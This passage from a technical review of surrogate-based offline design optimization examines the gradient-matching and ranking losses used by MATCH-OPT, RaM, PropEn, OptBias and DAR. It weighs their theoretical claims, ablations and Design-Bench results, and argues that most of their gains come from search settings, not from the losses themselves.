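The paths imitate a search that moves from poor designs to good ones, and training on them is much faster than training on every pair. The gradients still make training slow. The total running time was 4,785 seconds, compared with 45 seconds for plain gradient ascent on an ordinary surrogate. On Design-Bench, MATCH-OPT had the best average rank among the ten methods in the paper's main comparison.

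Hoang and colleagues motivate the squared-error term in step 4 with a second bound, which includes the largest error in value. As printed, this bound improves on the first only if the surrogate's steepest slope is below $\lambda\ell$, which is one thousandth of $\ell$ on the continuous tasks. A surrogate that flat could not match the slopes of most functions. The condition is this strict because the proof drops a factor of $\lambda$. With the factor restored, the surrogate's steepest slope must be below $\ell$ by a margin that depends on the value error.

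### The Shekel test

To check the gradients directly, Hoang and colleagues used the Shekel function, a standard test function with several peaks, in four dimensions. They trained MATCH-OPT and an ordinary regression model on the same random designs, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 in each dimension. They measured each model's gradient error at 1,000 new designs from a normal distribution with variance $\alpha$, for $\alpha$ equal to 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The models did equally well at $\alpha = 1$, and MATCH-OPT's advantage grew as $\alpha$ fell.

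The training and test distributions have the same center, so lowering $\alpha$ moves the test designs inward, although the paper describes a smaller $\alpha$ as a larger departure from the training data. A typical training design lies about 2 units from the center, and a typical test design at $\alpha = 0.1$ lies about 0.6 units from it, where the training designs are densest. The experiment therefore shows better gradients in the middle of the data. A test of extrapolation would need an $\alpha$ above 1 or a different center.

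### What the loss measures

The formula that relates the true gradient to differences in score applies to the surrogate as well. If MATCH-OPT computed the integral exactly, it would get

$$(x'-x)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla \hat f_\theta\big(x + t(x'-x)\big)\,dt = \hat f_\theta(x') - \hat f_\theta(x).$$

The gradients disappear, and only two predictions remain. Write $r_i = y_i - \hat f_\theta(x_i)$ for the residual, the part of a measured score that the surrogate fails to predict. The loss for a pair is then $(r_i - r_j)^2$, and its average over all pairs in a dataset of $N$ designs is

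$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}(r_i - r_j)^2 \;=\; 2\,\mathrm{Var}(r) \;=\; 2\,\min_c\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(y_i - \hat f_\theta(x_i) - c\big)^2 .$$

This is twice the squared error that remains after adding the best constant to every prediction. Exact gradient matching over all pairs is therefore ordinary regression with a free constant, just as RankCosine is close to regression with a free scale. The last layer of a neural network normally has an adjustable constant already, so squared error and exact gradient matching then have the same best surrogates, apart from that constant, although training may approach them differently.

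In their appendix, Hoang and colleagues take the key step of rewriting the loss in terms of differences in $f - \hat f_\theta$, but they still present gradient matching as an alternative to regression. Momeni, Uhlich and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Surrogates for Gradient-based Black-box Optimization*, make the simplification explicit and compute their version of the loss from predictions alone.

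The exact loss also fails to correct the ripple from the start of this section. The rippled surrogate's residuals stay within $\pm 0.01$, so its loss for a pair can't exceed $0.02^2 = 0.0004$, even though its slopes are off by up to 10.

### Which parts go beyond regression

MATCH-OPT differs from regression in its choice of pairs and in its rough estimate of the integral.

Each pair on a path comes from neighboring bins, so the two designs have similar scores, though they may lie far apart in the design space. If the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across 50 bins, neighbors differ by about 0.02. A surrogate that predicts 0.5 for every design misses each rise by about 0.02, and its average loss is about 0.0005. A surrogate that gets the trend right, with independent errors of 0.05 (one standard deviation), has a loss of about 0.005 if the integral is exact. Training on the matching loss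 alone would therefore favor the flat surrogate, which is useless for search. The squared-error term prevents this, because the squared error is 0.083 for the flat surrogate and 0.0025 for the one that follows the trend.

A more useful effect of the rough integral is that it penalizes ripples in the surrogate. On the line from $x = 2$ to $x = 3$, the rippled surrogate's actual rise is wrong by only 0.007, but the estimate from six gradients is wrong by about 1.2, because each gradient includes the slope of the ripple. The loss for the pair is about 1.5 instead of 0.00005, so training with the rough integral would tend to remove the ripple.

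Once the surrogate fits the measured scores at both ends of a line, the matching loss equals the squared error from integrating the surrogate's slope with the trapezoid rule. This error is zero if the surrogate follows a straight line or a parabola between the two designs, and usually positive if its slope fluctuates, so the loss acts as a smoothness penalty. Hoang and colleagues report that five intervals worked best in practice, which may be because more intervals would weaken this penalty and bring the loss closer to ordinary regression.

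The penalty acts only on lines between measured designs. In the one-dimensional example, none of these lines extends past $x = 3$, and the false peak is at $x = 7.1$.

### Does a lower loss mean smaller gradient errors?

The theory needs a link between the training loss and the largest gradient error, which Hoang and colleagues try to establish in an appendix. Let $h = f - \hat f_\theta$ be the surrogate's error as a function of the design. They correctly show that if the loss is zero for every pair of designs in the whole space, $h$ is constant and the gradients match exactly. For a loss above zero, they argue that training shrinks the differences $h(x) - h(x')$, which lowers the steepest slope of $h$, and that this slope bounds the gradient error.

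The last of these steps is right, but the middle one fails even with unlimited data, because a lower average difference does not make a function smoother. If the error is $h(x) = 0.01\sin(1000x)$, the average of $(h(x)-h(x'))^2$ over a long interval is about 0.0001, and the steepest slope is 10. If training changes the error to $0.005\sin(4000x)$, the loss falls by three quarters, but the steepest slope doubles to 20.

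The gap is wider with a finite dataset, because the loss involves $h$ only at measured designs, and the surrogate with the false peak fits all of them exactly. A low loss implies accurate gradients at other designs only under some further assumption about the network or the true function.

### Comparing near neighbors

A difference between two designs is informative about the local slope only if they are close together. Momeni and colleagues therefore compare each design $x$ with its $K$ nearest neighbors $x'_1, \ldots, x'_K$ in the dataset, and average

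$$\Big|\big(f(x) - f(x'_k)\big) - \big(\hat f_\theta(x) - \hat f_\theta(x'_k)\big)\Big|.$$

A surrogate that fits every measured score exactly has zero loss here too. The choice of neighbors matters when the fit is imperfect, as it usually is. Errors that change slowly across the design space add little to the loss, because neighbors share them, while errors that change sharply from one design to the next add a lot. Slowly changing errors also harm gradient ascent much less than sharp ones. However, this approach is sensitive to noise, which can easily exceed the small differences in score between neighbors. Each comparison also measures the slope in only one direction, so a handful of neighbors can't determine the gradient at a design described by 60 numbers.

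Momeni and colleagues tested the gradients on a simulated network of coupled oscillators, where they could compute the exact answer. They trained the same neural network on 1,000 examples with their neighbor loss and with ordinary absolute error. Their loss lowered the relative gradient error by more than 27 percent with seven inputs and more than 20 percent with ten. Adding neighbors did not always help, and the best number depended on the problem.

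The other experiments allow new measurements. At each step, the true simulator evaluates the current design, and the surrogate only supplies the direction of the next move. The surrogate then retrains on the enlarged dataset. One task was to choose 10 component sizes for an amplifier circuit, starting from 500 random circuits and adding five per round. The neighbor loss reached an average quality score of 9.01 after 50 rounds, compared with 8.86 for ordinary training after 200. In an optics task with 3,600 settings, the neighbor loss reached a final error of 0.090, compared with 0.117 for ordinary training and 0.103 for Bayesian optimization. Both losses used the same network, so these results are good evidence that nearby comparisons improve gradients around the data. They don't show how well the method searches with a fixed dataset, because each new measurement here gives the surrogate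 accurate data at the current design.

### Learning the gradient as a separate output

The equivalence with regression depends on the surrogate being a single function whose slopes are the derivatives of its values. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2024) avoid this equivalence in *Offline Stochastic Optimization of Black-Box Objective Functions* by training a network $v_\theta$ that outputs a gradient directly, with one number for each input variable. They look for designs that score well on average when the score also depends on conditions outside the designer's control, such as the weather's effect on a communication network. $v_\theta$ learns the gradient for each combination of design and conditions, and the search averages it over the conditions recorded in the dataset.

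An arbitrary field of arrows need not be the gradient of anything. In two dimensions, the field $v(x_1, x_2) = (-x_2, x_1)$ points counterclockwise around the origin. A search that followed it around the unit circle would add up a rise of $2\pi$ and return to where it started, so no score could have this field as its gradient. Dong and colleagues use two training terms to discourage such fields:

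- The balance term penalizes violations of $\partial v_j/\partial x_i = \partial v_i/\partial x_j$, which every gradient of a smooth function satisfies.
- The path term draws up to 64 random curves between two measured designs, adds up the predicted rise along each, and trains on the curve where the total is furthest from the measured difference.

They call the method Deep Gradient Interpolation and compare it with an ordinary regression network whose gradients guide the search. In 50 runs with 128 training examples each, the new method reduced the relative shortfall from the best known value from 0.217 to 0.075 on the Zakharov function and from 0.798 to 0.551 on the Rosenbrock function. The two methods tied on the Trid function. With larger datasets the results were mixed, and regression did better on two engineering problems when the search started from random designs.

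The ablations are more informative. With small datasets, the regression network's gradients were good early in training and then deteriorated. The true gradients are unavailable in practice, so a user wouldn't know when to stop. A version of the new method without the balance and path terms, trained only on straight lines between data points, deteriorated in a similar way. The method therefore worked because of these two terms, not because it matched the measured differences, even though an ordinary surrogate automatically satisfies the conditions they enforce. The terms probably help by constraining the network at many designs away from the straight lines, which would smooth its output there.

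### Moving each design toward a better neighbor

PropEn, from Tagasovska, Gligorijević and colleagues (2024), in *Implicitly Guided Design with PropEn*, does without a surrogate. It adapts matching, a technique that economists use to compare people who received a treatment with similar people who did not:

1. Pair each design in the dataset with every design that lies within a chosen distance and has a higher score, up to a chosen limit on the improvement.
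2. Train a network that takes the first design of each pair as input to output the second.
3. Feed a starting design into the network, feed the output back in, and repeat until the design stops changing.

With squared error, the best output for a design is the average of its better neighbors. If the data evenly fill a small ball around the design and $f$ is nearly linear inside it, the better designs occupy the uphill half of the ball, and the average step toward them points along the gradient. Tagasovska and colleagues prove a version of this. They state that the network's output approaches a multiple of the gradient, but their proof concerns the step from the input to the output.

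PropEn learns the gradient's direction but not its length, because the length of that step doesn't depend on how steep the function is. In a ball, the step's length depends only on the radius and the number of dimensions, and in 60 dimensions the average step is about a tenth of the radius.

Real data usually don't fill a ball evenly, so the average shifts toward denser regions. A second theorem drops the assumption of even data but requires each match to improve the score by at least some amount $\delta_y$. If the squared distance between matched designs is below $2\delta_y/\mu$, with $\mu$ as before, the step makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the gradient. A stricter version of the condition gives a smaller angle, but requiring large improvements over short distances leaves few pairs to train on.

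Tagasovska and colleagues also prove that the outputs stay in regions where data are common. The bound subtracts a penalty that grows with the spread of the better neighbors, since the average of two distant clusters may fall in the empty space between them. The result does not fully rule out exploitation of the surrogate, because it applies only to the best possible output for designs that have better neighbors in the dataset, and the best design in the dataset has none. In the one-dimensional example, matching designs one unit apart gives the pairs $0 \to 1$, $1 \to 2$ and $2 \to 3$. A network that learned to add 1 would fit them perfectly. Starting from 3, it would propose 4, the true optimum, and then 5, 6 and 7, because the training pairs contain no signal to stop at 4.

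The experiments used small datasets. For aircraft wing sections, Tagasovska and colleagues compared PropEn with a generative model steered by a surrogate, and counted how many test shapes gained a better lift-to-drag ratio. With 500 training shapes, basic PropEn improved 96 percent of the test shapes and the steered model improved 60 percent, though the steered model's results varied widely between runs. With 200 training shapes, basic PropEn improved 39 percent and the steered model 7 percent.

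They also made and tested antibodies in the laboratory, starting from eight existing antibodies against three targets. Of PropEn's 93 designs, 94.6 percent bound their target and 34.4 percent bound it more strongly than the starting antibody. Two bound at least ten times as strongly. The closest competitor, a guided diffusion model, reached 92.9 and 22.6 percent on the first two measures. However, it was tested on only four of the eight starting antibodies, and on those four, 6 of PropEn's 30 designs were improvements (20 percent), compared with 19 of the diffusion model's 84 (23 percent). The comparison with walk-jump sampling, another generative method, is more convincing. On the seven starting antibodies that both methods used, 32 of PropEn's 82 designs were improvements, compared with 5 of walk-jump sampling's 105.

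### Gradients from synthetic functions

Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks*, start from the observation that MATCH-OPT's gradients become much less accurate when data are scarce. Their method, OptBias, adds training data from invented functions that resemble the true one:

1. Fit 128 Gaussian processes to the measured designs, each with slightly different smoothness settings. Their average predictions give 128 smooth functions that roughly agree with the data and differ elsewhere.
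2. On each function, run 100 steps of gradient ascent and 100 steps of gradient descent from the measured designs. Sort the resulting designs by their synthetic scores to form a rising path.
3. Train a network on these paths with the gradient-matching loss. The training uses meta-learning, which looks for initial weights from which a single update fits any one of the functions well.
4. Fine-tune the network on the real measurements with the same loss, and run gradient ascent on it.

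Unlike MATCH-OPT, this method trains the surrogate on examples beyond the dataset. The slopes of these examples come from the Gaussian processes, so the method relies on the true function being similarly smooth. Fadhel and colleagues checked some of the high-scoring synthetic designs against the true function and found that they covered high-value regions.

In the main test, each method had scores for only the worst 1 percent of a benchmark's offline dataset. The table gives the best normalized score among 128 proposals, averaged over four runs. The goal in the RNA tasks is to find a 14-letter sequence that folds into a given shape.

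| Method | Ant | D'Kitty | TF-Bind-8 | RNA 1 | RNA 2 | RNA 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on ordinary regression | 0.734 | 0.831 | 0.782 | 0.475 | 0.497 | 0.317 |
| MATCH-OPT | 0.859 | 0.912 | 0.438 | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.166 |
| OptBias | 0.960 | 0.947 | 0.945 | 0.503 | 0.540 | 0.450 |

OptBias was the best of ten methods on four tasks and a close second on D'Kitty and RNA 3. MATCH-OPT beat ordinary regression on the two robot tasks but did much worse than regression on all four sequence tasks. Its score of 0.438 on TF-Bind-8 barely varied between runs and was close to 0.439, the best score in the full offline dataset. The searches started from designs in that dataset, with their scores hidden, so MATCH-OPT probably never improved on its best starting design. Its RNA scores did not vary between runs at all, which suggests it failed the same way there.

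The synthetic functions clearly help, but the role of gradient matching is less certain. When Fadhel and colleagues trained on all the synthetic functions at once instead of using meta-learning, the scores on the four sequence tasks fell back to MATCH-OPT's level. When they used synthetic data from ExPT, an earlier method that does not follow rising paths, the Ant score fell from 0.960 to 0.701, while the RNA 3 score rose from 0.450 to 0.518. They did not run an ablation that trained on the same synthetic paths with squared error. Since exact gradient matching is so close to regression, that comparison would show whether OptBias needs the matching loss or only the synthetic data.

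## Benchmark results and how much the loss contributes

Papers on offline design usually compare whole methods, which differ in their networks, training schedules and search settings as well as their losses. A method's high place in a benchmark table is therefore weak evidence that its loss is effective. The published ablations for RaM largely separate the effect of the loss from that of the rest of the method, and they indicate that the loss accounts for a small share of RaM's performance.

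### Does better ranking go with better search?

Before proposing RaM, Tan and colleagues studied which measure of a surrogate's quality correlates with good search results. They trained five kinds of surrogate with eight random seeds each: ordinary regression; the conservative method of Trabucco and Kumar; the three voting surrogates of Chen and colleagues; IOM, which trains a network to represent the dataset and the proposed designs in similar ways; and ICT, in which three surrogates train one another with guessed labels. They ran gradient ascent on each of the 40 trained models and recorded the best true score among 128 proposals. They also measured each model's squared error and AUPCC on the high-scoring designs that Design-Bench withholds from training.

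AUPCC compares the top of the surrogate's ranking with the top of the true ranking at every cutoff. Suppose the true order of four designs is A, B, C, D and the surrogate's order is B, A, D, C. The surrogate's first design is not the true best, its top two match the true top two, its top three include two of the true top three, and its top four include all four. The precisions are 0, 1, 2/3 and 1. Plotting them against the share of designs covered (25, 50, 75 and 100 percent) gives the precision-coverage curve, and AUPCC is the area under it. For long lists, this area is nearly equal to the average of the precisions, which is 0.67 in this example.

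On a long list of designs, a perfect order gives an AUPCC of 1. A random order gives 0.5, because a random half of the designs contains half of the true top half. Even a completely reversed order gives $1 - \ln 2$, or about 0.31.

The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with the final score. A positive number means that surrogates with a lower error, or a higher AUPCC, tended to find better designs.

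| Task | Squared error | AUPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.161 | 0.257 |
| D'Kitty | 0.243 | 0.503 |
| Superconductor | −0.116 | 0.101 |
| TF-Bind-8 | −0.239 | 0.520 |
| TF-Bind-10 | −0.573 | −0.087 |

AUPCC does better on every task, by 0.364 on average, but its own correlations average only 0.26. With 40 independent models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.31 to be significant at the 5 percent level, and AUPCC's correlations exceed that only on D'Kitty and TF-Bind-8. The models also aren't fully independent, since each method was used for eight of them.

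The squared-error figures may not mean much. In a later table, Tan and colleagues list the errors of the same five methods on the withheld designs. ICT and the voting surrogates have errors of about 160,000 on Ant, 72,000 on D'Kitty and 8,000 on Superconductor, while the other three methods stay between 0.3 and 9.5. This looks like a mismatch of units. The square root of the Superconductor figure is about 92, a typical critical temperature in kelvins for a very good superconductor, so someone probably subtracted standardized predictions from raw temperatures. On the two DNA tasks, where raw scores are small numbers, the same two methods have by far the lowest errors. If the correlation study used these figures, its ranking by squared error mostly reflects the units used for each method. AUPCC doesn't depend on units, so this problem doesn't affect the study's AUPCC results.

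That half looks better when the results are averaged over seeds. On each task, the correlation between the five methods' published average AUPCC and their average scores in the paper's main table is between 0.5 and 0.9. Five methods are too few for any one of these correlations to be reliable, but all of them are positive.

The picture on Ant is less tidy when RaM joins the comparison:

| Surrogate | AUPCC on withheld Ant designs | Best Ant score of 128 |
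|---|---|---|
| Conservative method | 0.744 | 0.916 |
| IOM | 0.649 | 0.889 |
| RaM with RankCosine | 0.492 | 0.940 |
| RaM with ListNet | 0.474 | 0.949 |
| ICT | 0.443 | 0.915 |
| Ordinary regression | 0.363 | 0.273 |
| Three voting surrogates | 0.346 | 0.891 |

The two versions of RaM have the best scores on Ant, but they order the withheld designs no better than chance. The voting surrogates order them nearly backward, slightly worse than ordinary regression does, and still score 0.891. Search on Ant therefore doesn't succeed because of a correct order among the better designs. On Superconductor, ordinary regression has a slightly higher AUPCC (0.731) than either version of RaM (0.713 and 0.723). RaM orders the withheld designs better than ordinary regression on the other four tasks, and its two versions have the best average AUPCC ranks among these seven methods over all five tasks.

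One reason for the weak link is that the withheld designs are real designs from the original collection, whereas a search on the surrogate moves toward the highest predicted scores. A false peak far from both the training and withheld designs would not affect AUPCC. TF-Bind-8 is an exception because its table covers every possible sequence, so the withheld half contains all the better sequences that a search could propose. AUPCC also has its highest correlation with the final score on this task.

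### RaM trained with squared error

RaM's average rank among 22 methods is 2.2 with ListNet and 2.7 with RankCosine. The next best average is 5.9, for BDI, which adjusts designs so that their scores can be predicted from the dataset and vice versa. Average ranks don't show how far apart the methods' scores are, and some of the gaps are small. On Superconductor, RaM with ListNet scores 0.517 and ordinary gradient ascent scores 0.510. On TF-Bind-10, RaM's best score of 0.675 is barely above the 0.673 of REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning baseline that comes last on both robot tasks.

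Tan and colleagues also trained RaM with squared error, changing nothing else in the procedure. This is the paper's most useful experiment for judging the loss. The table compares this version with RaM using ListNet and with the ordinary gradient-ascent baseline. The last column estimates the random error in ListNet's gain, assuming the ± figures are standard deviations over eight independent runs.

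| Task | Ordinary gradient ascent | RaM with squared error | RaM with ListNet | Gain from ListNet | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.273 ± 0.023 | 0.933 ± 0.032 | 0.949 ± 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| D'Kitty | 0.853 ± 0.018 | 0.957 ± 0.013 | 0.962 ± 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Superconductor | 0.510 ± 0.028 | 0.507 ± 0.028 | 0.517 ± 0.029 | 0.010 | 0.014 |
| TF-Bind-8 | 0.969 ± 0.021 | 0.962 ± 0.031 | 0.981 ± 0.012 | 0.019 | 0.012 |
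| TF-Bind-10 | 0.646 ± 0.037 | 0.674 ± 0.044 | 0.670 ± 0.035 | −0.004 | 0.020 |

When squared error replaces ListNet, RaM keeps about 98 percent of its improvement over ordinary gradient ascent on Ant and about 95 percent on D'Kitty. None of ListNet's gains over squared error reaches two standard errors, and the average gain of 0.009 is about 1.5 standard errors.

If Tan and colleagues had entered only the squared-error version in their main table, it would have had the best average rank, about 3.1 among 21 methods, ahead of BDI at 4.7. That version is a regression surrogate, and the paper presents the comparison as evidence against regression.

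Squared error also does well among the ten losses that Tan and colleagues tried in RaM. ListNet has the best average rank (2.0), followed by RankCosine (3.2), squared error (3.9), RankNet (4.4) and ListMLE (6.0). The first three use more of the measured values than their order, while RankNet and ListMLE use only the order. If the benefit came from discarding the values, those two should have ranked best. RankNet and squared error score almost the same on every task, so discarding the values seems to have neither helped nor hurt.

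Losses designed to get the top of a search-engine ranking right did not do well overall either. LambdaRank, which weights each pair by how much swapping the two items would change a standard measure of search quality, had the best Superconductor score (0.528) but an average rank of 6.8. ApproxNDCG, a smooth version of that measure, ranked ninth and scored only 0.551 on TF-Bind-10. Tan and colleagues suggest that their simple network could not benefit from such elaborate losses.

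ListNet was picked as the best of ten losses using the true scores, so the optimizer's curse applies here too, and some of its small lead is probably luck. A lead of 1.5 standard errors would be weak evidence even if ListNet had been picked in advance, and picking it afterward makes the evidence weaker.

Two of the paper's ablations show how much the scores can change without a clear cause. One varies the length of the training lists from 10 to 2,000 designs. ListNet scores 0.949 on Ant with lists of 1,000, but 0.920 with 500 and 0.918 with 1,500. At all eight other lengths, it scores below the 0.933 that squared error reached with lists of 1,000. The other ablation removes the rescaling of the surrogate's outputs before the search. A model trained with squared error on standardized scores already has outputs on roughly the right scale, so the rescaling should hardly matter. Yet removing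 it lowered the Ant score from 0.933 to 0.913, more than switching from squared error to ListNet raised it.

### Why ordinary gradient ascent fails on Ant

Ordinary gradient ascent scores 0.273 on Ant, far below the best training design's 0.565. If the loss doesn't cause RaM's recovery, some other part of the procedure must cause it.

RaM with squared error still scored 0.928 when Tan and colleagues dropped the random lists of designs and trained on ordinary batches, so the lists don't explain its advantage over the baseline. Without them, the method is a standard network of the same size as the baseline's, trained by regression and searched by gradient ascent, which is what the baseline is supposed to be. ListNet scores 0.938 in RaM's procedure without the random lists, but only 0.280 when Tan and colleagues put it into the baseline's code, again without the lists and with rescaled outputs.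 On this task, the choice of code therefore changes the score by about 0.66, while the choice between squared error and ListNet in RaM's procedure changes it by about 0.01.

The baseline's code comes from the Design-Bench project, whereas RaM has its own implementation, so the two may differ in several ways at once. RaM keeps the network with the lowest validation loss, applies a small penalty to large weights, and uses the search settings from the papers on ICT and the voting surrogates.

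Those search settings are the most likely explanation. For the continuous tasks, they are 200 steps of size 0.001. In the correlation study, Tan and colleagues used these steps with Adam on standardized designs. Adam rarely changes a coordinate by more than about the step size in one step, so the whole search can move each of Ant's 60 coordinates by roughly 0.2 standard deviations at most. A search that short is unlikely to reach a distant false peak, whatever loss was used to train the surrogate.

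The results fit this account. All ten losses in RaM score between 0.918 and 0.949 on Ant, including those that do badly elsewhere. ICT, the source of some of these settings, scores 0.915, and the voting surrogates reach 0.891 despite ordering the better designs almost backward. MATCH-OPT also searches in steps of 0.001 and scores about 0.93. In later experiments by Fadhel and colleagues, gradient ascent on ordinary regression scored 0.734 on Ant with only 1 percent of the training data, so regression can do better than 0.273. Running the Design-Bench code with RaM's search settings would settle this, but the paper doesn't include such a run.

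### Swapping the loss in other methods

The most favorable evidence for ranking losses is an experiment in which Tan and colleagues replaced squared error with ListNet in nine existing methods, including gradient ascent, Bayesian optimization, CMA-ES and MATCH-OPT. In 45 comparisons across the five tasks, the best score rose in 37, stayed the same in six and fell in two. The median gain was 1.7 percent.

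A few gains were much larger. REINFORCE improved by 28 percent on Ant, from 0.248 to 0.318, but this is still well below the best training design. The voting surrogates rose from 0.662 to 0.710 on TF-Bind-10, a gain of more than twice the spread between seeds. MATCH-OPT, by contrast, gained less than 2 percent on every task.

These results are so regular that they are hard to dismiss, but the regularity is also a little puzzling. Most of the gains are smaller than the spread between seeds, so if the runs were independent, ListNet should have done worse by chance in more than two comparisons. The comparison would be more precise than the spreads suggest if both versions of a method ran from the same seeds, but Tan and colleagues don't report whether they did. Taken at face value, the experiment supports a real but small benefit from ListNet. It doesn't show that the benefit comes from ignoring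 values, because ListNet preserves the differences between scores and gives extra weight to good designs. The natural comparison would be a squared error with similar weights, which the paper does not include.

The experiment also leaves out several methods that depend on the scale of the predictions, including the conservative method, which explicitly penalizes overestimation. It therefore can't show whether adding a ranking loss to such a penalty would help.

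### Typical proposals

All the scores so far are for the best of 128 proposals. The median shows how the typical proposal fares:

| Method | Ant | D'Kitty | Superconductor | TF-Bind-8 | TF-Bind-10 | Average rank of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient ascent | 0.136 | 0.581 | 0.471 | 0.582 | 0.470 | 11.2 |
| RaM with RankCosine | 0.566 | 0.881 | 0.356 | 0.544 | 0.462 | 11.0 |
| RaM with ListNet | 0.579 | 0.888 | 0.359 | 0.552 | 0.467 | 7.4 |
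| MATCH-OPT | 0.587 | 0.887 | 0.381 | 0.435 | 0.471 | 8.0 |
| Best training design | 0.565 | 0.884 | 0.400 | 0.439 | 0.467 | |

RaM with ListNet still has the best average rank, but the methods' average ranks are much closer together. RaM with RankCosine drops from second place to the middle of the ranking, nearly tied with ordinary gradient ascent.

The two methods rank similarly but do well on different tasks. The typical robot design from ordinary gradient ascent is very poor, while RaM's is about as good as the best one in the dataset. On the other three tasks, ordinary gradient ascent has the higher median. The gap is largest on Superconductor, at 0.471 against 0.359, which is several times the spread between seeds. These results would be expected if RaM's search stays closer to its starting designs, which is safer where the surrogate is wrong but limits improvement where it is accurate.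 On Superconductor, a search that moves farther may also score higher by exploiting errors in the learned model that supplies the "true" scores.

A method can have a high best-of-128 score even when its typical design is poor. CMA-ES has the highest Ant score in the main table, 1.712 with a spread of 0.754 between seeds, but its median is −0.041, below the worst design in the full hidden dataset. A few lucky designs therefore improve its average rank, which is based on the best proposal. Tan and colleagues don't give medians for RaM with squared error, so it is unknown how much the ranking loss contributes to RaM's median scores.

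### MATCH-OPT in its own tests and in others'

Hoang and colleagues tested MATCH-OPT on the five usual tasks and on Hopper, with four runs per task. Its average rank for the best proposal was 2.8 among ten methods. CMA-ES came second with 3.7, although the paper's text names the conservative method as the runner-up. MATCH-OPT won outright only on D'Kitty, whereas CMA-ES won three tasks outright but came last on D'Kitty and seventh on Hopper. MATCH-OPT also led for the median proposal, with an average rank of 3.5 against 4.2 for the next method. Hoang and colleagues present their method as reliable across tasks, and their tables support this.

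To see what the squared-error term contributes, they removed it from the training loss:

| Version of MATCH-OPT | Ant | D'Kitty | Hopper | Superconductor | TF-Bind-8 | TF-Bind-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without squared error | 0.924 | 0.945 | 1.172 | 0.739 | 0.941 | 0.954 |
| With squared error | 0.931 | 0.957 | 1.572 | 0.732 | 0.977 | 0.924 |

The squared-error term helped on four of six tasks. The paper gives no spreads for the version without it. Judging by the full method's spreads, the improvements on Ant and D'Kitty are small enough to be due to chance. The improvement of 0.036 on TF-Bind-8 probably isn't, since the spread there is 0.004.

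The ablation seems to change two things at once. The paper says the reduced version used the original matching loss, which averages over all pairs of designs, while the full version matches gradients along rising paths. Apart from error in approximating the integral, matching over all pairs is regression with a free constant, so the reduced version already included regression. A more informative test would remove the gradient-matching term and keep squared error, with the same network and the same short search. Hoang and colleagues instead compare MATCH-OPT with ordinary gradient ascent, which also scored 0.271 on Ant in their tests.

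RaM's ablation provides a rough substitute for this missing test. In Tan and colleagues' runs, RaM with squared error matched or beat MATCH-OPT on all five tasks. The two tied at 0.933 on Ant, and the gap was widest on TF-Bind-8, where RaM with squared error scored 0.962 and MATCH-OPT 0.824. The networks differ, so the comparison is not clean, but it gives no sign that matching gradients improves on regression when the search is equally short.

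MATCH-OPT placed fifth of 22 in that evaluation, with an average rank of 8.0. Much of the fall is due to its TF-Bind-8 score. Hoang and colleagues had reported 0.977 with a spread of 0.004, but Tan and colleagues, using the released code and settings, obtained 0.824 with a spread of 0.067. Ordinary gradient ascent scored about the same on this task in both papers (0.954 and 0.969), so the gap can't be due to a difference in how they scale scores. Scaling probably does differ on Superconductor and TF-Bind-10, where nearly every method tested in both papers scores much higher in the earlier one.

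MATCH-OPT's ranking fell less for the median proposal, where it tied for second place in the evaluation by Tan and colleagues. This somewhat supports the claim of reliability.

### DAR and its choice of rivals

In the tests by Lyu and colleagues, DAR, which trains mainly on pairs of one top design and one lesser design, had the best average rank of the seven methods, at 1.6. RaM averaged 2.6, and ROOT, a generative method that learns to turn low-scoring designs into high-scoring ones, averaged 3.0. DAR was first on both DNA tasks and second on the other three.

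The RaM in this comparison is the RankCosine version. Lyu and colleagues explain that DAR uses a pairwise loss and that RankCosine was the best pairwise loss in the earlier paper. That would be a good reason in a study of pairwise losses, but it leaves the stronger version of RaM out of a comparison of complete methods:

| Method | Ant | D'Kitty | Superconductor | TF-Bind-8 | TF-Bind-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
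| DAR | 0.941 | 0.959 | 0.506 | 0.988 | 0.686 |
| RaM with RankCosine | 0.940 | 0.951 | 0.514 | 0.982 | 0.675 |
| RaM with ListNet | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.517 | 0.981 | 0.670 |
| RaM with squared error | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.507 | 0.962 | 0.674 |

If RaM used ListNet instead of RankCosine, its average rank would be 1.8 and DAR's would be 2.0, reversing the order of the top two. The differences between DAR and either ranking version of RaM are small compared with the spread between runs. Against RaM with squared error, DAR has a clear advantage only on TF-Bind-8, and that advantage disappears if the squared-error model trains on ordinary batches, which raises its TF-Bind-8 score to 0.983.

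DAR's lead also depends on its margin, the gap that the loss requires between two predictions. Lyu and colleagues tested six margins, and their choice of 0.4 scored higher than the neighboring values, 0.3 and 0.5, on all five tasks. With a margin of 0.3, the Ant score falls from 0.941 to 0.927 and the TF-Bind-10 score from 0.686 to 0.659. If the paper's main table used the scores for 0.3, DAR's average rank would be 2.7, behind RaM at 2.2.

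Lyu and colleagues describe DAR as stable over a reasonable range of settings, and in absolute terms it is, since no margin they tried lowers any score by much more than 0.05. But the leading methods score so closely that changes of this size decide their order. There is no obvious reason why the chosen margin of 0.4 should be better than both 0.3 and 0.5 on robots, superconductors and DNA. The runs at 0.4 probably just happened to be favorable.

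### A later comparison by another group

*Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 methods on the five usual tasks and a sixth, finding the best mixture of five text sources for training a language model. RaM came fourth with an average rank of 6.2 and MATCH-OPT sixth with 9.2, while ordinary gradient ascent averaged 14.0. RaM's Ant score was 0.904, lower than the RaM paper reported for either version.

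This table is only partly an independent test, because Yang and colleagues took baseline results from the paper on ROOT where they could. MATCH-OPT's scores and spreads on Ant, D'Kitty and TF-Bind-8 are identical to those of Hoang and colleagues, and its score and spread on Superconductor are identical to those of Tan and colleagues. The table omits the 0.824 on TF-Bind-8, the least favorable result from the earlier re-evaluation. Anyone counting the papers in which MATCH-OPT does well would count some runs twice.

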